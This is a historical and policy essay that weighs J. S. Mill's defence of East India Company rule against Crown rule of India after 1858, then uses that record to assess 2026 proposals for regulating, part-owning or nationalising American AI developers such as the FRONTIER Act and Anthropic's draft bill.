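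The leaders of both parties upheld the convention that India was above party, which suited them because a minister who could invoke it had less to fear from his own backbenchers. In 1893, MPs voted for examinations in India against the wishes of both front benches. Mill had worried about how party conflict would affect India, but he gave less thought to agreement between the parties, which could leave Indians with no one in Parliament able to help them.

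Some of the worst quarrels were between members of the same party. Curzon resigned in 1905 after a dispute with Lord Kitchener, the commander-in-chief in India, who wanted to remove the separate military member from the Viceroy's council. The Conservative government in London largely sided with Kitchener. Anjaria (2009), in *Curzon and the Limits of Viceregal Power*, writes that the government accepted Curzon's resignation "with alacrity", despite his long list of reforms. She traces such clashes partly to old personal relationships, some going back to Eton. St John Brodrick, the Secretary of State who opposed Curzon, had been his friend for decades.

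### The resignation of Austen Chamberlain

The inquiry into the Mesopotamian campaign gave MPs a much better reason to attack a minister than most debates on India did. The force that surrendered at Kut in April 1916 had been too small for its advance on Baghdad, and the medical services had broken down so badly that wounded men lay untreated for days. Lord George Hamilton, the former Conservative Secretary of State, chaired the commission.

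The commission reported in June 1917. It put the largest share of the blame on Sir John Nixon, the general in Mesopotamia, followed by the Viceroy, Lord Hardinge, and the commander-in-chief in India. It gave a smaller share to Austen Chamberlain, who had supported the advance as Secretary of State. The government then proposed a further judicial inquiry. Chamberlain said he could not run a department while a court examined his conduct, and resigned in July. Hardinge, by now the senior official at the Foreign Office, also offered to resign, but the Foreign Secretary would not accept his resignation.

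The parties did not divide over this. Chamberlain was a Conservative in a coalition under a Liberal Prime Minister, and a Conservative had chaired the commission that criticised him. Leading men of both parties had approved the advance on Baghdad, so neither party could blame the other for it. Edwin Montagu, a Liberal, told the Commons during the debate that the Government of India was too rigid for modern purposes, and within a week he replaced Chamberlain. Policy hardly changed under him. Chamberlain had been working with the new Viceroy, Lord Chelmsford, on a statement about self-government, and in August Montagu announced that Britain's aim was the gradual development of responsible government in India.

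This episode supports Mill's complaint about parliamentary responsibility more than his forecast about party. Chamberlain did lose office, but more than a year after the surrender, and he was not the man most at fault. He was in the War Cabinet by the following spring.

### The Conservative revolt of 1931 to 1935

The Act of 1919 required a commission to review the reforms after ten years. Lord Birkenhead, the Conservative Secretary of State, appointed it two years early, in 1927, because he did not want a Labour government to choose its members. This was the kind of party motive Mill had described, but Birkenhead chose members from all three British parties, under the Liberal Sir John Simon. None of the seven was Indian, and most Indian politicians boycotted the commission.

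In October 1929 the Viceroy, Lord Irwin, declared that India's progress would naturally lead to dominion status, the position Canada and Australia held in the empire. Irwin, a Conservative, made the declaration with the approval of a Labour government. Stanley Baldwin, the Conservative leader, supported him, but many of Baldwin's followers did not. Winston Churchill left the party's front bench over India in January 1931.

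From August 1931 the National Government, a coalition made up mostly of Conservatives, continued the policy. Sir Samuel Hoare, its Secretary of State for India, wanted elected ministers to run the provinces. He also planned a federation of the provinces and the princely states, in which the Viceroy would keep control of defence and foreign affairs. Churchill and his allies fought the plan for four years and came closest to defeating it among Conservative Party members.

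| Vote | With the government | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative conference, October 1934 | 543 | 520 |
| Conservative Central Council, December 1934 | 1,102 | 390 |
| Commons, second reading, February 1935 | 404 | 133 |
| Commons, third reading, June 1935 | 386 | 122 |

About eighty Conservatives voted against the bill on its second reading. Most of the other opponents were Labour members, who thought it gave Indians too little. If MPs had voted strictly by party, Hoare would have had no trouble.

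British politicians could still use India to advance their own ambitions. Baldwin's friends suspected that Churchill wanted the leadership, as Gladstone's rivals had suspected of Gladstone in 1879. Churchill also looked in Lancashire for something to use against his opponents. In April 1934 he accused Hoare and Lord Derby, the county's most powerful Conservative, of pressing the Manchester Chamber of Commerce to soften its evidence on Indian tariffs. A committee of the House cleared both men. But Churchill probably believed what he said about India, because his opposition kept him out of office for years and he continued it long after it had stopped helping him.

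The revolt failed to stop the bill, but ministers became more cautious because they needed to hold the party together. A joint committee of both Houses replaced direct elections to the federal lower house with indirect ones, which worried Conservatives less. Mill's forecast needs a small correction here, because ministers had more to fear from members of their own party than from the opposition, and Indians got a weaker reform as a result.

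### Viceroys and governors

Mill had wanted Viceroys to come from outside the Indian service, and nearly all of them did. After Canning, only Sir John Lawrence had made his career in the Indian civil service, and most of the others were peers with experience of British politics or diplomacy.

Governments did not always choose viceroys for their ability. Lytton was a diplomat and poet who had never worked in India, and Disraeli turned to him after several other men had refused the post. Party loyalty did not always decide the choice either. Lord Salisbury's Conservative government chose Lord Lansdowne, who had served under Gladstone, and a Labour government chose Lord Willingdon, a former Liberal MP.

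The governorships of Madras and Bombay were easier to use as rewards. In 1880 Gladstone's government gave Madras to William Adam, the Liberal chief whip, who had just helped organise the party's election victory. Adam did have some experience of India, having worked in Bombay as a young man. Shortly before it fell, Disraeli's government had sent Sir James Fergusson, one of its own supporters, to Bombay, and the Liberals left him there until 1885. Crown rule did not introduce this practice, since politicians had also held these governorships under the Company.

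### The civil service

Mill's main fear was that political favour would spread to the permanent service, but this largely did not happen. Spangenberg (1976), in *British Bureaucracy in India*, dates the competitive examination for the covenanted service from 1855. A minister in London could not put a friend's son into the service if he failed the examination. The men who passed came to fill almost all the important administrative offices, except those of Viceroy and Governor of Madras or Bombay, and most of the higher judicial ones. They ran some 235 districts and supplied the lieutenant-governors of the large northern provinces.

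Parliament also protected the senior posts. In 1861, the year Mill warned that exceptions would multiply, it passed an Act that reserved a long list of offices for members of the service. The authorities in India could appoint an outsider to one of these offices only for special reasons, and the appointment lapsed unless the Secretary of State and a majority of the Council of India approved it.

Seats on the Viceroy's council were not on the list, and one appointment there, Evelyn Baring's, looks very much like what Mill feared. Baring supported the withdrawal from Kandahar, and he had been private secretary in India to his cousin Lord Northbrook, who was now in Gladstone's cabinet. But Baring was exceptionally able. According to Wolf, General Charles Gordon strongly urged Ripon to ask for him, though the two men had never got on. Gordon's own appointment was a better example of careless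 patronage. Ripon had made him private secretary because he admired his character, and Gordon resigned at Bombay before the work had properly begun.

Examinations could control entry to the service but not promotion within it. Spangenberg found an obsession with status and promotion almost everywhere in the officials' private papers. He argues that this obsession shaped policy, and that historians have made the service look more high-minded and better educated than it was. The rivalries he describes were mostly among officials, over provinces, departments and schools of thought, so they are evidence of self-interest within the service rather than of British parties handing out jobs.

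Mill had treated a closed service as the cure for favouritism. It kept out most friends of ministers, but also Indians. Spangenberg counts only twelve Indians who had entered through the London examination by 1888. He also concludes that the officials' concern for their own standing held back political and administrative reform. Their resistance therefore did not depend on instructions from a British party.

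## Would the Company have governed better?

The Crown inherited its civil service, which kept most Indians out of senior posts, from the Company. Like this exclusion, many faults of Crown rule began before 1858, so they cannot prove that Mill was right to prefer the double government. Whether he was right depends on what the Company did with its share of power between 1784 and 1858.

In 1861 Mill argued for an intermediate body on four grounds: its members knew the country, had no duty except to the governed, gained little from misrule and stood outside party politics. His argument also requires that such a body have enough power for these virtues to matter.

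### What the directors knew

The directors knew more about India than the ministers did. Philips (1940), in *The East India Company 1784-1834*, counted 110 directors in that half-century, and well over half of them had lived in India. Most of the twenty-seven Secretaries of State after 1858 had probably never visited India.

This advantage was shrinking, though. In 1794, twenty of the thirty directors had lived in India, counting the six who were taking a compulsory year out of office. In 1832, only fifteen of the thirty had. Until 1834 the directors filled their committees by seniority, so a new director usually spent about twelve years on subordinate committees, such as shipping and warehouses, before he reached the one that revised most despatches. By then, Philips writes, a former official's knowledge of Indian politics was probably out of date.

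The men who drafted the despatches often knew India only from papers. In 1819 the directors decided that their clerks were not able enough for this work and brought in three outsiders: a retired Bengal judge, the novelist Thomas Love Peacock, and Mill's father, James, who had written a history of India without going there. John Stuart Mill never went either. In this respect the Company's London office was much like the India Office under Godley.

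The Council of India's membership rules should have ensured that it knew the country as well as the Court of Directors had, but the Council had much less control over what went into the despatches.

### Duty and profit

Mill's second premise was untrue for most of the Company's history. The Company had no trade to protect after 1833, but until then it was a trading business as well as a government, and shipowners and City merchants competed to place their men among the directors.

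Mill was more convincing when he denied that the Company profited from misrule. Parliament had fixed the dividend at 8 per cent in 1784 and 10½ per cent in 1793, so shareholders could not raise it by extracting more money from India. The directors' main reward was patronage, the right to nominate young men to the Company's service. A Commons committee estimated that a civil appointment would fetch £3,500 if a director sold it, which was illegal. Philips calculates that at such prices each director's yearly share was worth £5,000 to £6,000. The Court forced out two directors for selling appointments in the 1790s, and others used theirs to keep seats in Parliament, but Philips thinks that on the whole the directors distributed appointments honestly.

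Patronage gave the directors a reason to want more territory, yet they generally opposed conquest. Lord Wellesley, Governor-General from 1798 to 1805, conquered much of India against their wishes. As he did so, the number of army cadets the directors could appoint rose from an average of 134 a year to 338. This is good evidence for Mill, since the directors resisted a policy that was enriching them.

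The directors were less disinterested about who should join the civil service. In 1833 Parliament ordered them to nominate four candidates for every vacancy and choose among them by examination. The directors objected to the details, successive Presidents of the Board of Control did not insist, and in 1837 Parliament passed an amending Act that made the scheme optional. In Philips's words, the directors had "cleverly and quietly cheated Parliament", and they kept their patronage until 1853. Mill later called competitive examination the greatest improvement the old system of appointments could have received, but his intermediate body had helped to delay it for twenty years.

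### Party and power

Much of the Company's strength had come from its supporters in Parliament, although Mill praised it for standing apart from Parliament. According to Philips, British party politics stayed out of the Company's headquarters to a remarkable degree until the early 1830s. But 45 of the 110 directors sat in Parliament at some time, and the directors' influence over ministers rose and fell with the number of MPs connected with the Company or with India. There were 60 such MPs in 1784, 103 in 1806, when the Court of Directors was at its strongest, and only 45 by 1834.

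By the time the Company had stopped trading, the Board could nearly always get its way. The Chairman and his deputy resigned in October 1833 because they did not want to be mere instruments of the ministry. In June of that year, Henry St George Tucker, a director, had warned that the Court would become "a screen interposed between the Government and the British people". Mill used the same image against the proposed Council of India twenty-five years later, without mentioning that a director had applied it to the Company.

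More than twenty years before Crown rule, a change of party in London had already decided who governed India. In the mid-1830s the directors nominated Sir Charles Metcalfe, the Company's most distinguished official, as Governor-General. The Board refused him, and ministers chose Lord Heytesbury. Then the government changed, and the new ministers cancelled Heytesbury's appointment before he sailed and sent Lord Auckland, without first discussing it with the directors.

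The strong, disinterested body Mill described existed only briefly, if at all. The Court was strong while it had ships and trade to defend, and it lost much of its independence as it lost those commercial interests. Mill partly admitted this when he stressed in the petition that ministers already had "the deciding voice". That point was a fair answer to people who blamed the Company for the rebellion, but it also means the Company cannot take most of the credit for what went well.

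Philips nonetheless supports part of Mill's theory. He thinks a strong, independent Court would have benefited India, because it was the only effective check on Presidents who usually knew little about the country. He credits London with stopping Bengal's officials from imposing their system of district administration on other provinces. The directors' preference for peace also slowed expansion and gave each new conquest time to settle, but the two boldest Governors-General, Wellesley and Lord Hastings, still made the largest conquests of the period.

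### The First Afghan War

In 1837 a Persian army, encouraged by a Russian diplomat, marched on Herat in western Afghanistan. British officials feared that its advance would bring Russian influence closer to India. Captain Alexander Burnes, the Company's envoy in Kabul, reported that its ruler, Dost Mohamed, would prefer a British alliance to a Persian or Russian one. Dost Mohamed wanted help recovering Peshawar from the Sikh ruler Ranjit Singh. Auckland, anxious not to offend Ranjit Singh, offered Dost Mohamed almost nothing, and in 1838 decided to replace him with Shah Shuja, an exiled king living on a British pension. British troops took Kabul the next year. In January 1842 Afghans destroyed the force as it retreated from the city.

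The Court of Directors had no part in the decision. Sir John Hobhouse, the President of the Board, later told a Commons committee "Alone I did it". According to *Lord Auckland's Administration*, he meant that he had authorised the war without consulting the directors. His despatch crossed with Auckland's report of what Auckland had already arranged. In 1858 Hobhouse, by then Lord Broughton, predicted that a Secretary of State would govern better without a council.

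The Secret Committee had once been a better safeguard. In 1802 Lord Castlereagh, then President of the Board, twice tried to send sealed orders through it, and both times its members made him show them the contents. Philips writes that the committee often returned drafts for changes until 1829, when Lord Ellenborough, as President, confined it to its strict legal role of passing on the Board's orders. Qatar Digital Library's *Afghanistan Affairs* records that Auckland's government was still sending it papers on Afghanistan from camp in March 1838. The committee's three directors could therefore follow events, but they could not stop the war or tell their colleagues about it.

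The radical MP John Roebuck accused ministers of acting "in direct opposition to the well-known feelings of the East India Company", according to Hansard's *War with Affghanistan*. If he was right, a full debate in the Court might have changed the policy. Several retired men with long Indian experience thought the plan mad. Mountstuart Elphinstone, who had led a mission to the Afghans thirty years earlier, said that Britain could take Kabul but could never keep Shah Shuja on the throne of "a poor, cold, strong, and remote country". Mill could fairly cite the war as a warning against leaving India to a minister.

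But experts helped to start the war. Auckland was in the hills at Simla, far from his council in Calcutta, and relied on two secretaries, William Macnaghten and John Colvin. Both belonged to the Company's civil service, and Macnaghten was one of the best scholars of Asian languages in India. Burnes, who gave better advice, was a Company man too. The government had plenty of knowledge, but Auckland took the wrong advice. Hobhouse also got some things right. According to Hansard, he sent a despatch in July 1839 warning against a permanent occupation of Afghanistan.

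India paid for the war. Hansard records the MP Henry Baillie's estimate that Indian government spending rose from an average of £17.0 million a year in the three years before the war to £19.7 million a year in the next four, an increase of £11 million over those four years. He attributed the whole rise to the war, which may overstate its cost. Baillie complained that the Commons had no control over any of this. The government had given it only extracts from Burnes's despatches, leaving out much of his case for Dost Mohamed. Hobhouse assured the House that the despatches had not been garbled, but a later speaker in Hansard's *Select Committee Moved For* cited John Kaye's 1851 history as proof that they had been.

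Forty years later Disraeli's government sent the mission to Kabul that led to the Second Afghan War. Henry Fawcett asked whether the Council of India had approved it. The Chancellor of the Exchequer, Sir Stafford Northcote, replied that such matters did not go to the Council, because they would once have gone through the Secret Committee (Hansard). The experts had no more say in 1878 than in 1838. Parliament had slightly more say than before, because it now had to vote on charging the cost of the war to India.

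### The recall of Lord Ellenborough

Ellenborough succeeded Auckland in 1842 and on 1 October proclaimed that the government was content with its natural limits and would devote itself to peace. Within six months he had annexed Sind, on the lower Indus, as *Lord Ellenborough's Administration* describes. He then fought the army of Gwalior, a large Indian state, and was considering a campaign against the Sikhs. The directors, alarmed at the cost, used their legal power to recall him in April 1844, according to Gilbert's *Ellenborough, Earl of*.

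They did so against the wishes of Sir Robert Peel's government. Joseph Hume, a radical MP, told the Commons that all twenty-three directors present had voted for the recall and that the twenty-fourth was ill. He thought eighteen of the twenty-four supported Peel's party. The Duke of Wellington, a member of the cabinet, called the recall the most indiscreet use of power he had ever known. The historian and former minister Thomas Macaulay defended it, saying that at least ten of the directors knew more about India than everyone on the government front bench put together (Hansard).

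This is the best single piece of evidence for Mill's comparative claim. Experts put their judgment of India's interests ahead of their party and removed a Governor-General whom ministers wanted to keep. After 1858, no one in London outside the ministry could remove a Viceroy. Eastwick, a former Deputy Chairman of the Company who had also sat on the Council of India, criticised Lytton's war in a pamphlet, *Lord Lytton and the Afghan War* (1879). As a Company director he could have voted to recall Lytton, but he no longer had that power, and Lytton stayed until his party lost an election.

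The power of recall was crude, however, because it let the directors punish a policy after the event but not prevent it. Sind remained British after the recall. The directors had even joined both Houses of Parliament in thanking the troops who conquered it and their general, though the pamphlet *India and Lord Ellenborough* notes that nobody thanked the Governor-General. Less than two years after the recall, under the successor whom Peel and the Chairs had agreed on, the Company was at war with the Sikhs anyway.

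The public also did not hear the directors' reasons at the time. Two directors told the Commons that publishing the correspondence would be harmful, Peel refused to produce it, and his government refused again in February 1845 (Hansard). Mill later claimed that the double government was more responsible than any other department because the minister's advisers were publicly known. In this case people knew who had made the decision but could not judge whether it was right.

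The directors also could not keep Ellenborough away from India's affairs. Peel's government made him an earl, and in 1858 Lord Derby made him head of the Board of Control. He lost that post over a despatch he wrote condemning Canning.

### Why before and after is a poor test

Comparing India under the Company with India under the Crown does not by itself show the effect of the Act of 1858. The Company's staff and procedures carried over, so government changed little in the first years, and the Company's men and habits may deserve some of the credit or blame for how India was governed in the 1860s.

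Other things changed at the same time. The rebellion left India with a large debt and a more expensive British garrison. The telegraph let ministers send orders in hours, and railways carried grain, troops and Lancashire's cloth into the interior. Parliament gave the vote to many more British men in 1867 and 1884, including workers in the cotton towns. Most of these changes would probably have come even if the Company had survived. Its directors would have faced the same campaign against the cotton duties, and a minister with the final say could have overruled them.

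Simple totals of famine deaths can be a misleading way to compare Company and Crown rule. *Lord Auckland's Administration* gives an estimate of about half a million famine deaths in the north-west in 1837 and 1838, under the Company. Auckland's camp of more than 20,000 people made the shortage worse as it passed through. The Orissa and Madras famines under the Crown each killed more, but the three famines differed in area and in how badly the rains failed. India also had no general census until the early 1870s, so estimates for earlier famines rest on much weaker evidence.

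A better study would compare otherwise similar places, one ruled by the Company and the other by the Crown. This is impossible within British India, because Parliament transferred all of it on the same day. The princely states might serve as a comparison, but the rebellion and British policy after it affected them too, and their early statistics are poor.

Economists have had more success studying differences in land law. Abhijit Banerjee and Lakshmi Iyer (2005) compared districts where British officials had given land rights to landlords with districts where they had given them to cultivators. Officials may have chosen landlords for places that already differed, so Banerjee and Iyer used the date of British conquest to allow for this. Decades after independence, the landlord districts still had lower farm yields and less investment in health and education. The study doesn't show which government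 was better, but it suggests that a decision made under the Company could do harm long after Company rule ended.

Mill himself described how the most important of these decisions went wrong. In 1793 Lord Cornwallis's government fixed Bengal's land tax permanently and recognised the local tax collectors as landowners. Cornwallis meant to protect the peasants' customary rights but left this to the courts, and poor tenants could not prove ancient rents before a distant judge. They became, in the words of the Company's *Memorandum* of 1858, "tenants at will", whom a landlord could evict as he pleased. Mill, who edited the *Memorandum* and wrote part of it, put this down to good intentions and inexperience, though by 1793 the Company had governed Bengal for almost thirty years. Because the Company had promised never to raise the tax, its successors could not easily undo the mistake.

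The two systems can still be compared fault by fault, as long as the comparison covers how they worked and not everything that happened to India.

| Fault | 1784–1858 | After 1858 | Worse under the Crown? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministers soon left | After about two and a half years | After two years and eight months | No |
| Parliament paid little attention | No budget debates from 1807 to at least 1833, but a long inquiry before each renewal | A budget debate most years, but no regular inquiries | Mixed |
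| Ministers began wars without their expert advisers | Afghanistan, 1838 | Afghanistan, 1878, with a vote on the cost | No |
| Nobody could remove a reckless Governor-General against ministers' wishes | The directors could | Nobody in London could | Yes |
| The minister's own staff wrote the orders | Only for most secret business | For nearly all business | Yes |
| Recruits needed a patron | Until the 1850s | Not for the civil service | No |

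Mill's claim holds for two powers that the directors had and the Council did not: recalling a Governor-General and writing the first draft of orders. The directors successfully recalled a Governor-General once in the Company's last quarter-century. The value of their drafting is harder to judge, because nobody can count the bad orders that a sensible draft kept ministers from considering. Most of the other faults of Crown rule had begun under the double government.

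### Rulers whom Indians could not remove

Many Indian critics thought that the choice between the Company and the Crown was not the main issue. Dadabhai Naoroji argued in *Poverty and Un-British Rule in India* (1901) that Britain drained India's wealth through salaries, pensions and other payments from Indian revenue. He quoted Company officials who had complained of the same drain long before 1858. Both the Company and the Crown had employed expensive foreigners and paid them with taxes from people who had no vote. By 1906, when he presided over the Indian National Congress, Naoroji was demanding self-government.

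Mill's own theory supports this diagnosis. He called responsibility to the governed "the greatest of all securities for good government", and used the point against ministers, who answered to British voters. But the Company's directors did not answer to Indians either, only to its shareholders. Mill also wrote that one people cannot govern another in the proper sense, and can only use it for profit or appoint good men to look after it. Indians could not dismiss those men for governing badly under either system.

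Mill replied that there was "but a choice of imperfections". If Indians were not yet fit to control their own government, as he believed, the best available rulers were those with the best motives. His reply has force because Parliament had no plan for an elected Indian government in 1858, and refusing to compare two bad systems would not have helped the people who had to live under one of them. Mill could also point out that a narrow electorate might have given control of Bengal to the landlords who were already exploiting their tenants.

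The answer then depends on whether Indians really were unfit, a premise recent scholars have attacked. Uday Mehta argues in *Liberalism and Empire* (1999) that liberals such as Mill placed all societies on a single scale of progress and treated Indians as children. Jennifer Pitts, in *A Turn to Empire* (2005), criticises as crude the line he drew between civilised and barbarous peoples. Lynn Zastoupil's more sympathetic *John Stuart Mill and India* (1994) traces how Mill learned from Company officials who wanted to govern with the support of Indian elites and Indian opinion. Such lessons would make his silence about Indian advisers in 1858 more surprising.

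Karuna Mantena's *Alibis of Empire* (2010) describes how, after the rebellion, the British defended their rule less as a way to improve India and more as a way to protect its traditional society from collapse. Mill's defence implied that British rule should end once India was fit to govern itself, whereas rule meant to protect tradition need never end. But Mill set no date and no test of fitness, and he left the judgment to the British, including officials whose careers depended on the answer.

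Mill also presented the choice as narrower than it was. Many steps were possible between an all-British government and a fully elected one, such as Indian members of the London council, examinations in India, or elected councils with power over taxes. In the petition he listed the kinds of experience the minister's advisers should have, including knowledge of each province and its social relations, but he did not suggest appointing an Indian. Even Indians he thought unready to govern could have told the directors what their land laws were doing to tenants in Bengal.

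## What follows for moving control of AI from firms to governments?

Several writers now cite the end of Company rule as a precedent for dealing with the firms that build advanced AI. How well it fits depends on whether a government plans to supervise a firm that still runs its own business, or to replace the firm and run the business itself. The double government was closer to supervision, although the Board of Control could rewrite the Company's orders as well as stop them. The Act of 1858 replaced the Company with Crown rule. Most current proposals come from the United States, where OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading AI developers, are based.

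### Regulating the developers

The main AI safety bill before Congress is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Large developers would have to publish a plan for managing the risk of a catastrophe, defined as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. The largest would also have to hire an independent verification organisation, a private body licensed by the Commerce Department, to judge whether the plan was good enough. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk.

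The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, supports the bill because it draws on private specialists and leaves the Commerce Department to license them and intervene only in an emergency. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an article in the Washington Examiner, argues that the government could not simply run the tests itself, because the tests do not exist yet. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) is less sure, because it thinks that with only about five leading labs, a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent. It was commenting on a different framework, under which a federal agency would evaluate each model before release but could not block it, and the developer could go ahead if the agency missed its deadline. The institute concluded that such a rule would bind developers only to the extent that the agency had the staff and tools to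 keep up.

The US government already has a crude way to block an AI model. On 12 June 2026 it used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's model Fable 5. Bullock (2026) writes in *Congress Should Do Something* that in practice Anthropic had to withdraw the model from everyone. He says the government used powers not designed for AI and gave the company no due process. According to the Cato Institute, the government also gave no public explanation. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June after a review (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

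Anthropic has both called for stronger regulation and tried to limit it. In June it proposed giving governments the power to block dangerous models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*, and Quartz (2026) quoted its call for "more serious and binding regulation". But Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D)*, relaying a report by Punchbowl, said that a Senate bill was on hold because of disagreements with Anthropic, including one over giving the Commerce Department a continuing power to seek injunctions.

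In October Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the draft would let the department block a model only if it persuaded a federal court that the risk was foreseeable and imminent. Critics called the draft weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Anthropic promised to rewrite the part that would override some state laws.

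### Replacing the developers or buying a share

In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, Schneier and Sanders (2026) propose turning both companies into public agencies if they fail in the financial markets. Bodies like the national laboratories would develop the models, and regulated utilities would run the data centres. Schneier and Sanders expect Congress to supervise this work more rigorously than investors have, and point out that Switzerland, Spain and Singapore already run public AI labs.

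Senator Bernie Sanders wants the public to own part of the firms instead. His bill would impose a one-time tax of 50 per cent on the stock of the biggest AI firms and place the shares in a public fund, according to PYMNTS's *Senate Bill Would Require AI Firms to Yield Half Ownership to Public* (2026). President Donald Trump has also shown interest in public stakes, according to PYMNTS's *Both Left and Right in Washington Eye Public Equity Stakes* (2026).

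Free-market groups oppose all of this. Adam Thierer, in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), writes that every major technological revolution brings calls for central control in the name of safety, jobs or sharing wealth. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *America Doesn't Need a New East India Company* (2026) argues that a government that owns shares in a company cannot regulate it neutrally, and may favour it in procurement, competition cases and export licences. Tech Policy Press suggests that companies might welcome a small public stake as political insurance.

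India gives some support to the worry about one body both running AI and supervising it. After 1858 the Secretary of State held the powers of both the Company and the Board, and no second office had to approve his dispatches to India. A public AI agency would have the same defect unless Congress kept a separate regulator to supervise it. Schneier and Sanders rely on Congress itself for oversight, but Parliament had full authority over India and seldom used it.

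### What users of the comparison leave out

Chesterman (2026), in *Silicon Sovereigns*, treats 1858 as a precedent for nationalising AI companies if their systems became so essential that regulation was not enough, though he sees no political appetite for it yet. Gautam Mukunda, in ThePrint's *AI is power-hungry in that other way* (2026), wants governments to limit the AI industry's power now, because Britain broke the Company's power only after the Company had ruled much of India for a century. The historian William Dalrymple concludes from the Company's fate that "states can master corporations", as Common Dreams reports.

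Parliament took over a very powerful company, but Chesterman and Mukunda both end the story in 1858 and leave out the Board of Control. Mukunda describes the Company as answerable only to its shareholders, although from 1784 a minister had the last word on its orders. Chesterman notes that the new Secretary of State answered directly to Parliament, the arrangement Mill expected to fail. Dalrymple's conclusion covers whether a state can take control, but not how well it will govern afterwards.

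The Competitive Enterprise Institute relies on Adam Smith, who attacked the Company in 1776 for being both merchant and sovereign. Smith was writing about a trading monopoly, so his criticism applies much less to the Company Mill defended, which had stopped trading a generation earlier.

### Where the analogy fits

Mill's premise that ministers would know less than the people they replaced fits AI well. Chesterman reports that by 2022 industry had released all but three of the dozens of significant models tracked by Stanford's AI index, and that companies' lawyers hopelessly outmatch the government's. Bullock argues that the federal government cannot build expertise in days or months, and should start building it before it needs to act.

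A government that took over AI firms would not necessarily keep their staff's knowledge. Most of the East India Company's staff moved to the Crown, since nobody else governed British India. Schneier and Sanders would put AI researchers on civil service pay and let those who disliked it go elsewhere. Any remaining private labs could hire the researchers who left.

Knowledge also has to reach someone who can use it. In Orissa a district officer warned of famine, and his superiors stopped him from investigating. Bullock criticised an earlier draft of the Obernolte-Trahan legislation because it protected employees who reported illegal conduct but not those who reported serious dangers that broke no law. The FRONTIER Act lets any member of the public report a critical safety incident in confidence, but it has no clause against retaliation.

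Mill's premise that the Company gained little from misrule does not fit OpenAI and Anthropic, which compete for customers and both filed in June 2026 to sell shares to the public. Good intentions at the start have not ruled out a profit motive either. Chesterman recalls that OpenAI began as a non-profit in 2015 and later took money from investors, whose profits it capped. Its board dismissed the chief executive in November 2023, but he was back within days and the company replaced the board.

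Mill's defence of the Company is therefore a poor argument for leaving AI to private firms. The licensed verifiers in the FRONTIER Act are closer to his intermediate body, since they would have to prove their independence from the industry. Public ownership, however, could give the government its own profit motive. Senator Sanders's fund would gain whenever AI shares rose, even if they rose because a company had released a model that the government's own experts doubted.

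Mill's argument about responsibility applies to some people affected by AI but not others. He thought responsible government worked in England because people could see the effects of a measure, complain and vote. Americans can do this when AI harms them, so his argument gives them little reason to fear regulation by their own government. Secrecy would weaken this protection. The FRONTIER Act exempts verifiers' reports from freedom-of-information requests, though developers would have to publish redacted copies.

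People in other countries are closer to the position of Indians under the Crown. The export order of June 2026 targeted foreign nationals, who had no vote in the matter. The FRONTIER Act excludes "lawful activity of the Federal Government" from its definition of catastrophic risk, so it would not protect people abroad from a lawful American military operation that used AI. The Week's *From East India Company to Big Tech* (2025), an article from India, argues that American technology companies are becoming instruments of state power, as the Company was for the Crown. International bodies do little to give people in other countries a say. Chesterman cites a United Nations report which found that seven rich countries had joined all of the most prominent efforts to govern AI, while more than a hundred countries had joined none.

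Foreigners still have more ways to protect themselves than Indians had. Their governments can make their own laws on AI, and Schneier and Sanders note that open-source and Chinese models are only a few months behind the leading American ones. Indians had no rival government to turn to, and Lancashire lost its influence over their tariff only when an elected Indian legislature gained a say in it.

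### How little one case can prove

India is a single case, and nobody can know how the Company would have governed it after 1858. The Crown taxed and policed a vast population, whereas AI developers sell a product that changes every few months. A public AI agency could therefore fail for reasons with no parallel in India, or succeed despite having every fault that Mill predicted.

A different precedent might also suggest a different conclusion. Chesterman reviews a book by Verity Harding, a former head of policy at the AI company Google DeepMind, who thinks today's fears about AI most resemble earlier fears about in vitro fertilisation. Britain responded with licensing and a ban on experiments with embryos more than two weeks old. Harding considers this a great success, but Chesterman thinks she overstates the success and that the limits were unusually easy to draw.

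We therefore cannot determine from the Indian record whether governments should take control of AI. The record can help us see what to look for in a proposal, because Mill was right that the procedures for conducting official business affect who holds power.

### Applying the Indian record to Anthropic's bill

*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) compares Anthropic's draft with the FRONTIER Act in detail. The table compares both with the India Office. The FRONTIER Act's Under Secretary is a new Commerce Department official for AI security.

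| Question | India after 1858 | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who drafts? | The minister's own staff, for most despatches | Licensed verifiers write the assessments, and the Secretary writes the order | Evaluators assess the models, and the Commerce Department writes a petition |
| Who must be consulted? | The Council, except on urgent or secret business | The Under Secretary, whose agreement the Secretary does not need | A federal court, which can refuse |
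| Who chooses the experts? | The minister, from 1869 | The Secretary appoints the Under Secretary, who licenses the verifiers | Evaluators certify themselves and register |
| Who pays the experts? | Indian taxpayers | Developers hire the verifiers, under conflict-of-interest rules | Developers may pay, but not according to the result |

The FRONTIER Act would have verifiers send each assessment to the developer and the government at the same time. This is better than the East India Company's "previous communication", in which the Chairs could drop whatever the President disliked before anything went on record. A verifier could still soften its findings after months of working inside a developer, but the developer would have no right to see the report first.

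The Under Secretary might easily become the kind of screen Mill warned about. The Secretary must consult this official before making an emergency finding and must give written reasons for it. But the FRONTIER Act does not require the Secretary to record the Under Secretary's disagreement, and the Secretary chooses the Under Secretary. Members of the Council of India could at least record their dissent in the minutes. Congress could provide a similar check by asking to see the Under Secretary's written advice with every order.

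Anthropic's draft has a stronger check, because a judge does not work for the Secretary and can refuse. But Hashim reports that the court would decide every question "without deference" to either the department or the evaluators. It would also have to consider the harm that blocking a model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, points out that the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available. The court would be independent, as Mill wanted, but it would lack the knowledge he also wanted and would have to learn the subject during an emergency.

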